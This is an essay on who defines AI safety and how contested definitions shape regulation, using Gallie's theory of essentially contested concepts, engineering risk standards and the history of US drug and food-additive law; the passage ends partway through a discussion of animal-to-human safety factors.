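# Who defines AI safety, and how changing definitions change regulation

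## What a definition of safety decides

AI safety is the common name for efforts to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. Legislators, regulators, companies and researchers all use the phrase, but they have different harms in mind. Some mean preventing catastrophes, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with an AI system's help. Others mean controlling content, so that a system does not produce abuse, dangerous instructions or whatever else its overseers rule out. In consumer protection, a safe AI product is one that does not injure its users.

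A system can be safe in one of these senses and unsafe in another. Suppose a law requires developers of powerful AI models to guard against events that would kill many people at once, and one developer fully complies. A fifteen-year-old then talks every night for months to a chatbot built on that developer's model, and the chatbot encourages her to stop eating. The model satisfies the safety law, but her parents call it unsafe, with good reason. More testing would not settle whether the model is safe, because people can agree on every fact about it and still disagree about what "safe" should cover.

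### Gallie's argument

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) gives the best-known account of disputes like this one. It starts from two quarrels about a painting. People who dispute whether a picture is in oils or in tempera agree about what oil paint is, so someone who knows paint can settle the question. People who dispute whether the picture is a work of art may agree about the paint, the canvas and the painter and still not settle the question, because they differ on the proper use of "work of art". Gallie thought that people dispute democracy, social justice and the Christian life in the same way. He held that no argument would ever end such disputes, but that the parties could support their positions with "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence".

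To show how this could happen among people who are thinking clearly, he invented a sport similar to skittles. Each team relies on a different strength in its bowling, such as speed, direction, height, swerve or spin. There are no points or judges. The champions are whichever team plays best, and spectators decide that for themselves. At any moment one team visibly has the largest and loudest following, but supporters of the other teams still call their own side the true champions because they think it bowls better. The teams therefore compete both for the title and for acceptance of their own criteria for awarding it.

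Gallie drew seven conditions from the example, and most of them fit safety well.

| Condition | Gallie's meaning | Applied to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisive | The word credits something with a valued achievement | To call a product safe is to recommend it |
| Internally complex | The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole | Safety takes in how likely a harm is, how bad it is and whom it strikes |
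| Variously describable | People can rank the parts in different orders without absurdity | One person puts rare disasters first, another everyday injuries |
| Open | Circumstances will change the achievement in ways nobody can predict | Chatbots brought risks that no designer of boilers had to think about |
| Used against rivals | Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | True of specialists in AI policy, less so of the public |
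| Common exemplar | All sides accept the authority of an original model from which their uses descend | Doubtful: engineering, medicine and online moderation have separate histories |
| Fruitful competition | The contest plausibly helps to sustain or develop the original achievement | Possible, but hard to show |

Gallie defined a contested concept by the conditions from "appraisive" to "used against rivals". He added two more, the exemplar and the fruitful competition, to distinguish a contested concept from a muddled one. Safety fits these two worst, but Gallie did not require a perfect fit and admitted that none of his own examples had one.

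Waldron, in *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?*, searched a database of law reviews and found the label "essentially contested" attached to bankruptcy, boycotts and motherhood, often by writers who meant only that people argue about these things a great deal. On his reading, "essentially" means that people disagree about a concept's central cases, which is different from vagueness at the border, such as the trouble everyone has with shades between blue and green. Some people take the United States as the clearest example of democracy, while others think it a poor one because it does too little for its worst-off citizens. Safety is contested in the same way. The parents of the fifteen-year-old see her chatbot as about as clear a case of an unsafe product as there could be, while an official whose job is to prevent engineered pandemics may think it falls outside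 the subject altogether.

### Confusion, interest and relativism

Gallie anticipated the objection that the disputants are merely confused. If one team is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, they could drop the word "champions" and hand out separate prizes. His answer is the common exemplar: the teams all learned the game by imitating the same original players, so they are arguing about the same thing. Ernest Gellner and John Gray doubted that anyone could distinguish contested from confused concepts in practice. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, attributes their doubt to neglect of the exemplar. He compares the contestants to heirs. American Christians of the right and the left cannot simply choose new names and part company, because they are fighting over "the family silver". Pennanen, in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested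 Concepts*, describes a remaining difficulty, the unity problem. If two groups apply a word by different criteria, it is hard to say why they share one concept rather than have two.

The objection has some force for AI safety, since nobody can trace weapons control, content moderation and product liability to a single tradition. Asking "safe from what?" can often resolve an argument about whether a model is safe. But money, legal duties and public trust become attached to the word "safety" once a legislature has funded a safety agency or a company has promised its customers safety. A group that gives up the word leaves these to its rivals, so it has a reason to fight for the word even when both sides understand each other perfectly.

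A more cynical charge is that each side picks the definition that serves it and presents the choice as principle. Gallie granted that this is usually a wise view of endless disputes in practical life. The political theorist Judith Shklar took this view of the phrase "the rule of law", which she thought ideological abuse and overuse had probably made meaningless. Waldron tests her verdict against the Florida recounts after the 2000 US presidential election, when almost every participant claimed to have the rule of law on their side. Many of the claims were self-serving, but they also reflected real disagreements, and the presidency depended on how these were resolved. People disagreed about whether a partisan official may use a discretion that the law gives her, whether vote counters need fixed rules or may judge a voter's intention, whether repeated lawsuits honour the law or abuse it, and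 whether judges should have the last word. So a slogan can serve an interest and still stand for a proposal that other people can examine. An AI company that favours a narrow definition of safety has an obvious commercial motive, but that motive doesn't determine whether its argument for the definition is good.

Relativism is the deeper worry. If no use of the word is the correct one, any use may seem as good as any other, and Gray wondered how there could be a contest that nobody can win. Gallie's 1956 paper had answered this kind of objection decades earlier with the example of a wavering supporter. A fine display by the fast bowlers convinces him that speed was part of what he already admired in the game, and he changes sides. The same display slightly shakes the firmer supporters of his old team and makes followers of more distant styles take notice. An argument can therefore have a force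 that even the unconvinced recognise, which is enough to separate better reasons from worse ones. Waldron warns that theorists can use "essentially contested" to avoid answering criticism of their analysis. Some claims about a contested concept are false, and Waldron's example is the claim that democracy is a living animal. Similarly, no sensible account of safety would pass a car whose brakes fail at random.

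Väyrynen's *Essential Contestability and Evaluation* compares two days, one with a long stretch of mild pain and the other with short bursts of severe pain. Which day was more painful depends on how one weighs intensity against duration, and people can coherently weigh them differently. "Painful" thus shows most of the marks of an essentially contested concept, although in his view praise or blame is not part of the word's meaning. Such disputes need not be unresolvable in principle. Safety, too, has several dimensions. Whether or not it meets all seven of Gallie's conditions, reasonable people weigh those dimensions differently, and a government that wants to regulate has to adopt some weighting.

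### Concept and conception

Waldron uses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between a concept, which is what the parties are arguing about, and a conception, which is one party's account of it. For example, one conception of democracy stresses electoral rights and another stresses economic equality. Similarly, "safety means no mass-casualty events" and "safety means no injured users" are two conceptions of safety.

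A legislature that writes "safe" into a law can define the word itself or leave a regulator, a court or a company to decide what it means. Either way, the chosen meaning determines which firms must run tests, what they must test for and who can bring a complaint.

Leaving "safety" vague can help people who disagree work together. In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer published a study of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, where amateur collectors, trappers, administrators and scientists cooperated without agreeing on what the work was for. They did so through what Star and Griesemer called boundary objects, such as specimens and maps, which each group could use in its own way but all could recognise as the same thing. The word "safety" can serve the same purpose. People who fear engineered pandemics and people who fear for lonely teenagers can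 sign the same declaration in favour of safe AI, provided that it does not go into detail. Their agreement is harder to maintain when an official has to decide whether a particular model counts as safe.

### The engineering definition

Engineers have the most settled definition of safety. Fearnley and Habli (2025) summarise it in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. They cite William Lowrance's 1976 work, among other sources, for this wording, and find the same idea in IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electrical and electronic systems, and in ISO 26262, its counterpart for road vehicles. The field has other definitions, but this one dominates in industry.

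In this tradition, risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. The relevant harms are to human health, property and the environment, and engineers have focused mostly on direct physical injury, such as death, burns and broken bones. Severe psychological injury also counts, as does a design that makes an accident more likely, such as a cockpit display so crowded that it slows a pilot's reactions. Fearnley and Habli argue that the arrival of AI has stretched the meaning of safety well beyond this list, through a process psychologists call concept creep.

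In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) applies the engineers' formula to the use of AI and asks to whom a risk is "unacceptable", and given what other considerations. He regards acceptability as a social matter rather than a technical one, and wants the people who would bear a risk, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision. Much depends on the setting. In surgery, for example, the expected benefit may justify deliberately cutting the patient.

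Even perfect measurement would not supply this judgment. Suppose engineers know for certain that a product will kill one in every million of its users each year. Many people would buy it if it were a chainsaw, but parents would want it off the shelves if it were a toy. The judgments differ because of who bears the risk, whether they chose it and what they get in return. Calculating the risk also requires value judgments. Combining likelihood with severity takes a scale for comparing harms, which means deciding how many broken wrists are as bad as one death. This is another form of Väyrynen's problem of the two painful days. Engineers can work out what follows from each scale and each threshold, but choosing between them needs some other justification.

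For general-purpose AI, the measurements are also poor. Habli points out that estimating likelihood requires a known purpose and setting, and that developers of such models often deliberately leave both open. One way to handle this uncertainty is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is free from unacceptable risk. It lets critics examine its assumptions, but someone still has to decide whether the argument is good enough.

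### Six questions about any safety standard

A law turns the general definition into a safety standard, which is the legal test that a product or firm must meet to count as safe, including who must prove it and to whom. Every such standard contains answers to six questions, whether or not its drafters thought about them. Suppose, for example, that children use a climbing frame in a town park 40,000 times in a year, and that five of them break a wrist but none dies or suffers lasting injury.

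1. Which harms count? If the town counts only deaths and lasting injuries, the frame has a perfect record. If it counts fractures, there are five. If it counts fright and humiliation there are more, and somebody will have to find out how many.

2. How much risk is tolerable? Five fractures in 40,000 climbs is one in 8,000. The frame passes if the town allows one in 5,000 and fails if it allows only one in 10,000.

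3. Do benefits count? Children get exercise from climbing, and some courage. If the town may weigh this against the wrists, a tall frame can beat a low one. If it looks at injuries alone, the low frame will usually win, and an empty lawn will beat both.

4. Who must prove it, and with what evidence? The burden of proof is the duty to show that something is safe, or that it is unsafe, failing which the other side wins. Say the frame is a new design with no accident record. If the maker must prove it safe before it opens, it stays shut until the tests are in. If parents must prove it dangerous, it stays open until enough wrists have broken to make their case.

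5. Who judges? The maker's own engineer, a town inspector and a jury could apply the same written test and come to different results. The inspector has seen hundreds of frames. The jury has seen one child's X-ray, and the engineer has an employer to think of.

6. What follows from failure? The town might put up a warning sign, fine the maker, make it pay damages or remove the frame. If the only consequence is a letter, the maker can afford to ignore strict answers to everything else.

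A dictionary definition of safety would mention the harms and perhaps the tolerable risk, but would leave out the burden of proof, the judge and the penalty as procedure. The law cannot leave them out, because the facts are usually incomplete and procedure determines what happens in the meantime. For example, a town could count every fracture as a harm but require injured families to prove, with engineering evidence they cannot afford, that the climbing frame was the cause and not the child's carelessness. Its definition would protect hardly anyone, even though it sounded generous. Definitional control is the power to settle which harms count, how much risk is tolerable, who bears the burden of proof and who judges. It may therefore belong partly to people who have no role in writing the definition.

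The law on mass deaths does not cover the fifteen-year-old's injury, so it requires nobody to prove anything about it. Her parents can try suing under product liability law, which makes a manufacturer answerable for injuries from a defective product, even if only one user is hurt. But the family would normally carry the burden of proof, a court would judge only after the harm had happened, and the usual remedy would be money. A legislature that wanted the developer to show in advance that the chatbot was fit for teenagers would have to add her kind of injury to the law's list of harms, move the burden of proof to the developer and appoint somebody to examine the evidence before release.

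## Drug law: safety as a judgment of benefit against risk, 1906 to 2000

In 1906 the US Congress required little more of drug sellers than an accurate label. By 1962 a company had to convince a government agency that a new drug was safe and effective before selling it. Over the same period, officials also came to treat a drug as safe if its benefits justified its risks.

### Honest labels

In the late nineteenth century, Americans could buy thousands of "patent" medicines, including one called Warner's Safe Cure for Diabetes. *The Story of the Laws Behind the Labels* (Janssen, 1981) describes how sellers put opium, morphine, heroin and cocaine in their products without listing them on the label, and promised to cure every disease and symptom. The public largely accepted that buyers should look out for themselves.

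Congress responded in 1906 with the Food and Drugs Act, which aimed to prevent the manufacture, sale and transportation of adulterated or misbranded goods. For drugs, both terms concerned whether the product matched its description. A drug was adulterated if it was sold under a name listed in the United States Pharmacopeia, the standard reference book of medicines, but differed from the book's standard of strength, quality or purity, unless the bottle plainly stated the different standard. A drug was misbranded if its label was false or misleading "in any particular", or failed to disclose alcohol, morphine and certain other substances. The Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, the forerunner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined samples, and the government then had to prove its case in court.

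In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a false promise of a cure did not count as misbranding under the Pure Food and Drugs Act. Prosecutors had charged the seller of "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer" with shipping medicines that he knew to be worthless, under labels that read "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, thought that Congress had aimed only at false statements about what an article was, possibly including its strength and purity. The Act's specific examples of misbranding, such as imitations and swapped contents, were all of that type. The Act also punished innocent mistakes, which Holmes thought fair for a wrong ingredient, but he considered it unlikely that Congress meant to punish "mistaken praise" in the same way. Finally, Congress had referred questions of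 misbranding to the Bureau of Chemistry, whose staff could determine what a bottle contained but were an odd choice to judge medical effects.

Justice Charles Evans Hughes and two colleagues dissented. Hughes pointed out that Congress had considered narrower wording and rejected it. He accepted that doctors disagreed about a great deal, and would have convicted only where a remedy was worthless on any medical view. But he called some claims "downright falsehoods", and sellers had already pleaded guilty to making such claims, including one who sold a cancer cure called "Cancerine". Under the majority's reading, the harms that counted depended on who assessed the drugs, so an Act enforced by chemists covered what chemists could detect.

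Congress tried to close the gap in 1912 by prohibiting "false and fraudulent" claims of a cure. Because of the word "and", prosecutors had to prove an intent to deceive as well as a falsehood, as Lehnhard (1973) explains in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. A seller could escape by showing that he believed in his remedy, and Janssen counts this as a major weakness in the law for 26 years.

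### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 Act

Sulfanilamide was a highly effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely for some time as tablets and powder. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported in June 1937 that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid. The firm's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. A few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have shown that it was poisonous, but no law required such a check. The company sent out 633 shipments, starting in early September.

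The victims, many of them children with sore throats, were ill for one to three weeks with symptoms of kidney failure. *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, in The Scientist, counts 105 dead (71 adults and 34 children), while Lehnhard gives 107. The FDA learned of the deaths on 14 October and assigned almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to search for the elixir. They went through 20,000 sales slips in one establishment. In South Carolina an inspector found a bottle on a lumber worker's grave, where his family had left his medicines, as was the local custom. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that the company had made and distributed, and the victims had drunk the rest.

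The FDA could seize the elixir only because of its name. Federal law did not prohibit the sale of a poisonous medicine, but "elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this product contained none. The agency made 25 seizures on a charge of misbranding. If Massengill had called the mixture a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no legal authority to ensure its recovery, and many more people would probably have died. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, called the charge "technical and trivial". The firm's owner, Samuel Massengill, regretted the deaths but denied any error in manufacture. "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part", he said. His position had some basis under the 1906 standard, because the bottles contained exactly what his chemists intended.

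Campbell had been pressing for a stronger law since 1933, and a bill was already before Congress. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the deaths alone would not have produced a statute. In a review of Carpenter's history of the agency for the magazine Asterisk, a former FDA employee writes that most of the victims were African-American men and that press coverage was limited. Public sympathy grew after a report co-written by the Department of Agriculture, then the FDA's parent department, drew attention to the death of a young white girl. On this account, officials who already wanted to redefine an acceptable drug used the disaster to do so.

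The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Congress, 1938) prohibited anyone from selling a "new drug" across state lines without first filing an application. The applicant had to include full reports of tests of whether the drug was safe under the conditions of use proposed on its label. Officials thus judged a drug's safety at a stated dose and for a stated purpose. They had to refuse the application if the tests showed that the drug was unsafe or failed to show that it was safe. The second ground moved the burden of proof to the manufacturer. An applicant could appeal to a court, but the court had to accept the officials' findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them.

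The burden of proof shifted only partly to companies. A company could begin selling a drug on the sixtieth day after filing an application unless officials refused or postponed it, and they could postpone it only until the 180th day. Companies therefore benefited when the FDA was too busy to review an application in time, and its workload was heavy. The FDA's *Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments* reports more than 6,000 applications in the first nine years, or about thirteen a week. Once a drug was on sale, officials could normally suspend it only by finding that it was unsafe. Drugs already on the market in 1938 could stay there unless the government proved them dangerous.

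The Act did not require anyone to prove that a drug worked, but officials began to consider whether drugs worked anyway, at least those for grave illnesses. They were therefore weighing benefit against risk a generation before effectiveness appeared in the statute. George Larrick, a later FDA Commissioner, told Congress in 1964 that many drugs were so dangerous that officials would have had to ban them automatically if they had not saved lives or done some other great good.

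### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies in Europe whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. In the United States, FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey used the 1938 Act to refuse it approval, but doctors still gave it to patients as an experimental drug, with few controls. Lehnhard cites a 1962 FDA survey that found 3,879 women of childbearing age had received it and nine of them had borne a malformed child. The agency's brochure *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* puts the number of American cases at 17.

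Congress passed the Drug Amendments that October. The main differences between the two statutes show how much further the burden moved.

| | 1938 Act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker must show | Safety for the use on the label | Safety and effectiveness for that use |
| Evidence | Adequate tests of safety, by all reasonably applicable methods | The same for safety; for effectiveness, "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, including tests on patients |
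| If officials do nothing | The maker may sell after 60 days | The maker may not sell; officials have 180 days, or longer by agreement, to approve the drug or offer a hearing |
| Taking a drug off the market | Officials must normally find that it is unsafe | Officials may also act if new evidence leaves its safety unproven or if proof of effectiveness is lacking; the Secretary may suspend approval at once in an emergency |
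| Harm that appears after sale | The maker need not report it | The maker must keep records and report it |
| Experiments on people | Exempt from approval if qualified experts conduct them | Officials may demand animal tests first; doctors must obtain consent, with exceptions |

The U.S. Congress' *Drug Amendments of 1962* defined "substantial evidence" as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". In a controlled investigation, researchers compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not, to separate the drug's effect from recoveries that would have happened anyway. A doctor's impression that patients had improved was no longer enough. The FDA also applied the new test to drugs that had entered the market under the 1938 Act. One maker of products containing citrus bioflavonoids submitted no such studies, lost its approvals and challenged the decision up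 to the U.S. Supreme Court. Janssen wrote in 1981 that companies had withdrawn or relabelled thousands of prescription products since 1962.

Congress responded to a safety disaster with a rule about effectiveness partly for political reasons. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, and existing law had kept it off the American market. But Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry, and his reform bill was in trouble. According to Carpenter, as Asterisk summarises him, Kefauver's subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*, which published it in July 1962. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in August, and by October Congress had passed the bill without the price controls Kefauver had originally wanted.

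A better reason was that people had come to recognise, as Janssen reports, that no drug is truly safe unless it is effective. Any drug strong enough to treat a serious disease will injure some of the people who take it, so a regulator who required harmlessness would have to reject most medicines. If the regulator accepts some injuries because other patients benefit, someone has to find out whether those patients do benefit.

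### Laetrile and the meaning of "safe"

The fullest statement of this reasoning came from a dispute over Laetrile, a drug that its users thought harmless. The name covered substances similar to amygdalin, which occurs in the kernels of most fruits, and supporters promoted them as a treatment for cancer. The FDA had found no adequate, well-controlled studies of the drug's safety or effectiveness. In 1975 terminally ill patients and their spouses sued to stop the government from blocking supplies. A federal appeals court ruled for the patients in 1978, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" had no reasonable application to people who would die of cancer whatever anyone did.

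Writing for a unanimous Supreme Court in *U.S. v. Rutherford*, Justice Thurgood Marshall (1979) rejected this argument. He wrote that few if any drugs are safe for everyone in all circumstances, and that the FDA's Commissioner generally considered a drug safe if its expected benefit to patients justified its risk. This is called a benefit-risk standard. It applied to dying patients as well, because they could still lose months of life or relief from pain.

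Suppose a drug kills two of every hundred people who take it. Under this standard, it may well be safe if it cures forty who would otherwise have died of cancer, but it is unsafe if it only relieves hay fever. A drug that does nothing can also be unsafe because, as Marshall observed, a patient may take it in place of a treatment that works. Doctors often cannot tell which cancer patients are terminal until afterwards, so an exemption for the dying would also reach people whom ordinary treatment might have saved. Marshall also listed earlier products sold as cancer cures, including coloured floodlamps and a paste of glycerine and Limburger cheese, whose sellers could have used such an exemption.

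The patients could have accepted all of this and still objected that the Commissioner was weighing benefit against risk on their behalf. Habli's view that those who bear a risk should help decide whether it is acceptable would give that objection some support. Marshall answered that Congress could reasonably have chosen to protect dying patients from worthless drugs, and that judges had no authority to override that choice. Patients might still get an unapproved drug by joining an authorised trial, and the National Cancer Institute had applied to test laetrile. Congress did not extend this weighing of benefits to food additives, and drafters of AI bills have since had to decide whether to include it in their own bills.

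### Carpenter's three kinds of power

The benefit-risk formula that Marshall endorsed came from the Commissioner. Congress had required drugs to be safe, and the officials who enforced the requirement had worked out what "safe" meant. Carpenter, a professor at Harvard, names this ability in *Science and Politics at the FDA*, an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive (2010) in which he distinguishes three kinds of power.

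Directive power is the ability to give orders, for example to admit inspectors or meet a manufacturing requirement. Gatekeeping power comes from the FDA's veto over new drugs. Companies try to predict how the agency will use its veto, and sometimes abandon a promising compound halfway through testing because they expect a refusal. The agency has then affected what patients can buy without issuing a decision, and the press rarely reports it. Carpenter (2007), in *Reputation and Power*, stresses how unusual the veto is. Many agencies can fine a company or seize its goods, but very few can keep a product from reaching the market.

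Conceptual power is the ability to shape the vocabulary, methods and tools of medicine. Carpenter's main example is the division of drug trials into three phases. Researchers usually begin with a few people to find a tolerable dose, go on to a small group of patients and finish with a large comparison. FDA officials established this sequence, and regulators around the world copied it. Carpenter also cites bioequivalence, the set of tests for whether a generic delivers a drug to the body in the same way as the original. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about fifteen years, gives smaller examples in "Drug Kingpin", his review of Carpenter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. He notes that ordinary-looking phrases such as "new drug application" and "new molecular entity" have become legal terms, with consequences for anyone who misreads them.

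This power comes from gaps in statutes. Congress required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" but left officials to decide which comparisons were good enough and which results, or endpoints, a trial should measure. Companies that wanted approval designed their trials to meet the officials' standards. In 1982, according to Asterisk, the young biotechnology company Genentech did not ask the FDA whether the endpoints in one of its studies were acceptable, and was astonished when the agency rejected the product. If the FDA had been unable to block the product, Genentech could have ignored the agency's opinion about endpoints, which suggests that conceptual power depends heavily on gatekeeping.

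Some companies had begun to run randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the drug, before 1962, so Carpenter's claim should not be taken to mean that the FDA invented modern drug testing. The agency's demand for rigorous evidence made the practice general. Asterisk's reviewer regards such requirements as tools for finding the truth, which give companies common terms for comparing drugs. Miller is more suspicious of regulators, who he thinks often expand their responsibilities and budgets out of self-interest. He complains that the FDA's leaders have in effect added requirements to the statute, such as proof that a new drug is better than existing ones. The same rule could both help to find the truth and serve the regulator's own interests.

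### Drug lag and the AIDS activists

In the 1960s and 1970s, academics and business leaders accused the FDA of causing a "drug lag", in which new medicines reached patients in Europe before they reached Americans. Miller sets out the reasoning behind the complaint. A regulator can err by approving a harmful drug or by delaying a beneficial one. The first mistake has visible victims and can lead to congressional hearings and end a career. The second usually goes unnoticed, because people who die for lack of an unapproved drug seldom know it exists. Officials who want to keep their jobs will therefore be too cautious.

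If a drug would save a thousand lives a year, delaying it by two years results in two thousand deaths, but no inspector will ever trace those deaths to the FDA as inspectors traced the elixir to its victims. The 1962 amendments placed the burden of proof on the manufacturer and kept a drug off the market if the FDA did not respond. Patients who need the drug go without it while the evidence is incomplete. A benefit-risk standard counts a drug's benefits once somebody applies for approval and proves them, but the standard itself does not hold the agency accountable for the time this takes.

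The obvious reply is the thalidomide case, since a quicker agency would have exposed many more American families to the drug. Carpenter gives a more general reply. He thinks people exaggerate the conflict between safety and access, and suggests that testing makes the whole market more trustworthy, which helps doctors and patients use new drugs with confidence. Neither reply refutes Miller's argument about incentives, which concerns how officials behave when a drug is good. But his argument on its own can't establish how many people died because of the delays, or whether those deaths outnumbered the lives that caution saved. The critics had little political success at the time. Asterisk's reviewer describes them as divided and unable to damage the agency's image.

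Between 1987 and 1992, AIDS activists confronted the FDA on behalf of people with a fatal disease and few treatments, and cancer patients made similar demands. Carpenter considers them far more effective than the drug-lag critics because they attacked the agency's moral reputation. The FDA found it harder to resist patients who said it was letting them die than an economist's estimate of lives lost to delay.

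The agency changed its practice to let patients with no alternatives take experimental drugs outside a trial, through "compassionate use" programmes. It also became willing to approve some drugs on fewer trials, or on surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that researchers expect to predict whether patients will live longer. One example is a count of immune cells in the blood, which takes weeks, whereas waiting for deaths can take years. Approval based on such measurements became known as accelerated approval.

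These patients were in a similar situation to the laetrile patients, who had asked for an exemption from the "safe and effective" standard. The AIDS activists instead got the FDA to change how much evidence, and what kind, it required before calling a drug safe and effective. The benefit-risk standard allowed this, since a person who will soon die without treatment can reasonably accept a larger risk and more uncertainty about it. Many histories credit the activists with forcing the FDA to change, while Carpenter thinks the agency adapted skilfully and kept its principles and its veto.

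Accepting weaker evidence has its own risk, because a drug may improve a measurement without helping the patient. In 2016 the head of the FDA's drug centre overruled her staff to approve Exondys, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, despite limited evidence of benefit. The drug-lag complaint has lost much of its basis. In 1992 the FDA began charging companies a fee for each new drug application, which paid for more reviewers. Asterisk's reviewer, who worked at the FDA from 2008, reports that in recent years the agency has reviewed drugs faster than any other in the world. Critics ask whether the fees make the agency too dependent on the companies it judges.

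### Tobacco: too dangerous to regulate

In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes under the same statute. It classified nicotine as a "drug" and cigarettes as "devices" that deliver it, and issued rules to restrict tobacco promotion and children's access to tobacco. It had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year and that most adult smokers had started as minors. Tobacco companies sued, and in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (2000) the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rules, 5 to 4.

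Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, started from the benefit-risk standard in *Rutherford*. A product under the FDA's authority may stay on the market only if it is safe and effective for its intended use, which means that a possible therapeutic benefit must offset its dangers. The FDA had documented the dangers of tobacco at length and could point to no therapeutic benefit, so if the statute applied, the agency would have to ban cigarettes. But Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965, relying on measures such as warnings and advertising limits, and had ruled out a ban. The FDA's evidence of harm therefore strengthened the case that it had no authority over cigarettes. The Court concluded that tobacco products "simply do not fit" and that the statute did not apply to them.

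The agency had anticipated the problem and proposed another meaning of "safe". It argued that cigarettes met the standard because banning them would harm public health more than leaving them on sale. The agency was comparing two policies, and the majority refused to accept that in place of weighing a product's benefits against its risks. The Court had adopted the Commissioner's definition of safety in 1979 and now held a later Commissioner to it, which limited the FDA's power to redefine the term.

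The strict definition was only part of the majority's case. Until 1995 the FDA had consistently said that it lacked authority over tobacco as companies ordinarily sold it, and Congress had several times rejected bills to grant that authority. The majority also doubted that Congress would let an agency decide the fate of such a large industry without saying so clearly. The FDA might therefore have lost even under a looser reading of "safe", although four justices dissented. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over tobacco in 2009, according to Tobacco Control Laws (*Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson*). Between the 2000 ruling and that change, the agency could regulate nicotine patches that helped people stop smoking but not ordinary cigarettes.

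## Food additives: a reasonable certainty of no harm, 1958 to 2026

The FDA applies a stricter safety test to food additives than to drugs. The maker must show with reasonable certainty that an additive will do no harm, and officials may not accept harm because the additive is useful. But the law exempts substances that experts generally recognise as safe, and companies have long decided for themselves which ingredients qualify.

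### Bleached flour and the government's burden

The 1906 Food and Drugs Act had no approval process for ingredients. It treated a food as adulterated if it contained an added poisonous or harmful ingredient "which may render such article injurious to health". Under this provision the government tried to condemn 625 sacks of flour that had been bleached with nitrogen peroxide gas and shipped from Nebraska to Missouri. The government's witnesses testified that the residue, 1.8 parts per million, might harm people who ate bread made from the flour. The company's witnesses denied it. The trial judge told the jury that the government did not have to prove the flour would injure anyone, because the case depended on the character of the added substance, not its quantity. The jury found the flour adulterated.

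In *United States v. Lexington Mill Co* (1914), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with an appeals court that the trial judge had been wrong, and the case went back for a new trial. The justices reasoned that if Congress had wanted to prohibit every trace of poison, it would have left out the words about injury to health. They cited a senator who had said during the debates that most of what people consume contains some kind of poison.

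The government therefore had to prove that the added substance might make the flour harmful. The Court set this threshold low. Because flour goes into bread, cake and gravy, and the old, the young and the sick all eat it, the government only had to show that the flour might possibly injure any one of them. But officials still had to produce evidence against each substance, so a lack of evidence favored the manufacturer who added an untested chemical.

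### The 1958 Amendment

In the *Food Additives Amendment of 1958*, the U.S. Congress moved the burden of proof to the maker. An additive counted as unsafe, and food containing it as adulterated, unless officials had issued a regulation setting out the conditions for its safe use. To obtain one, a company had to file a petition with full reports of its safety tests, a description of the additive's intended effect, and a practical way to measure how much of it was in the food. Officials had to refuse the petition if the data did not establish safety. They were supposed to decide within 90 days, or 180 at most, but unlike under the 1938 drug law, a late decision did not help the company.

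The food industry supported the Amendment, partly because the older law was stricter in one respect. That law had allowed poisonous additives only where food production required them or could not avoid them, as the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) describes. The FDA wanted to permit a chemical that was merely useful, as long as the amount in the diet was safe.

The Amendment specified only that "safe" referred to "the health of man or animal". The phrase that lawyers and toxicologists now quote comes from the Amendment's legislative history and from an FDA regulation, under which "safe" means a reasonable certainty in the minds of competent scientists that a substance is not harmful under its intended conditions of use. According to the FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016), Congress recognised that nobody could establish an additive's safety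 with absolute certainty. The same document records that the FDA declined public requests to define "harm" as well, because it had not proposed a definition and a new one would have affected all its food additive rules. Without a definition, scientists who agree about what a chemical does to a rat's liver may still disagree about whether the change is a harm.

Benefits matter much less for food additives than for drugs. If an additive is safe only up to a certain quantity, officials must check that it works and may not allow more than is needed for it to work. But a benefit cannot make up for harm. Suppose a preservative prevented ten fatal poisonings for every one it caused. It would fail because its maker could not show a reasonable certainty of no harm, even though a drug with the same record could well pass the benefit-risk standard.

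### From a rat's dose to a person's limit

To turn "reasonable certainty" into a number, toxicologists usually start by feeding different doses of the additive to groups of animals and looking for the highest dose at which they find no harmful effect. The 1958 Amendment required officials to apply whatever safety factors experts generally recognised as appropriate for animal data, and the FDA's regulations set the usual factor at 100. The conventional explanation is that people may be ten times as sensitive as the test animals, and some people ten times as sensitive as others.

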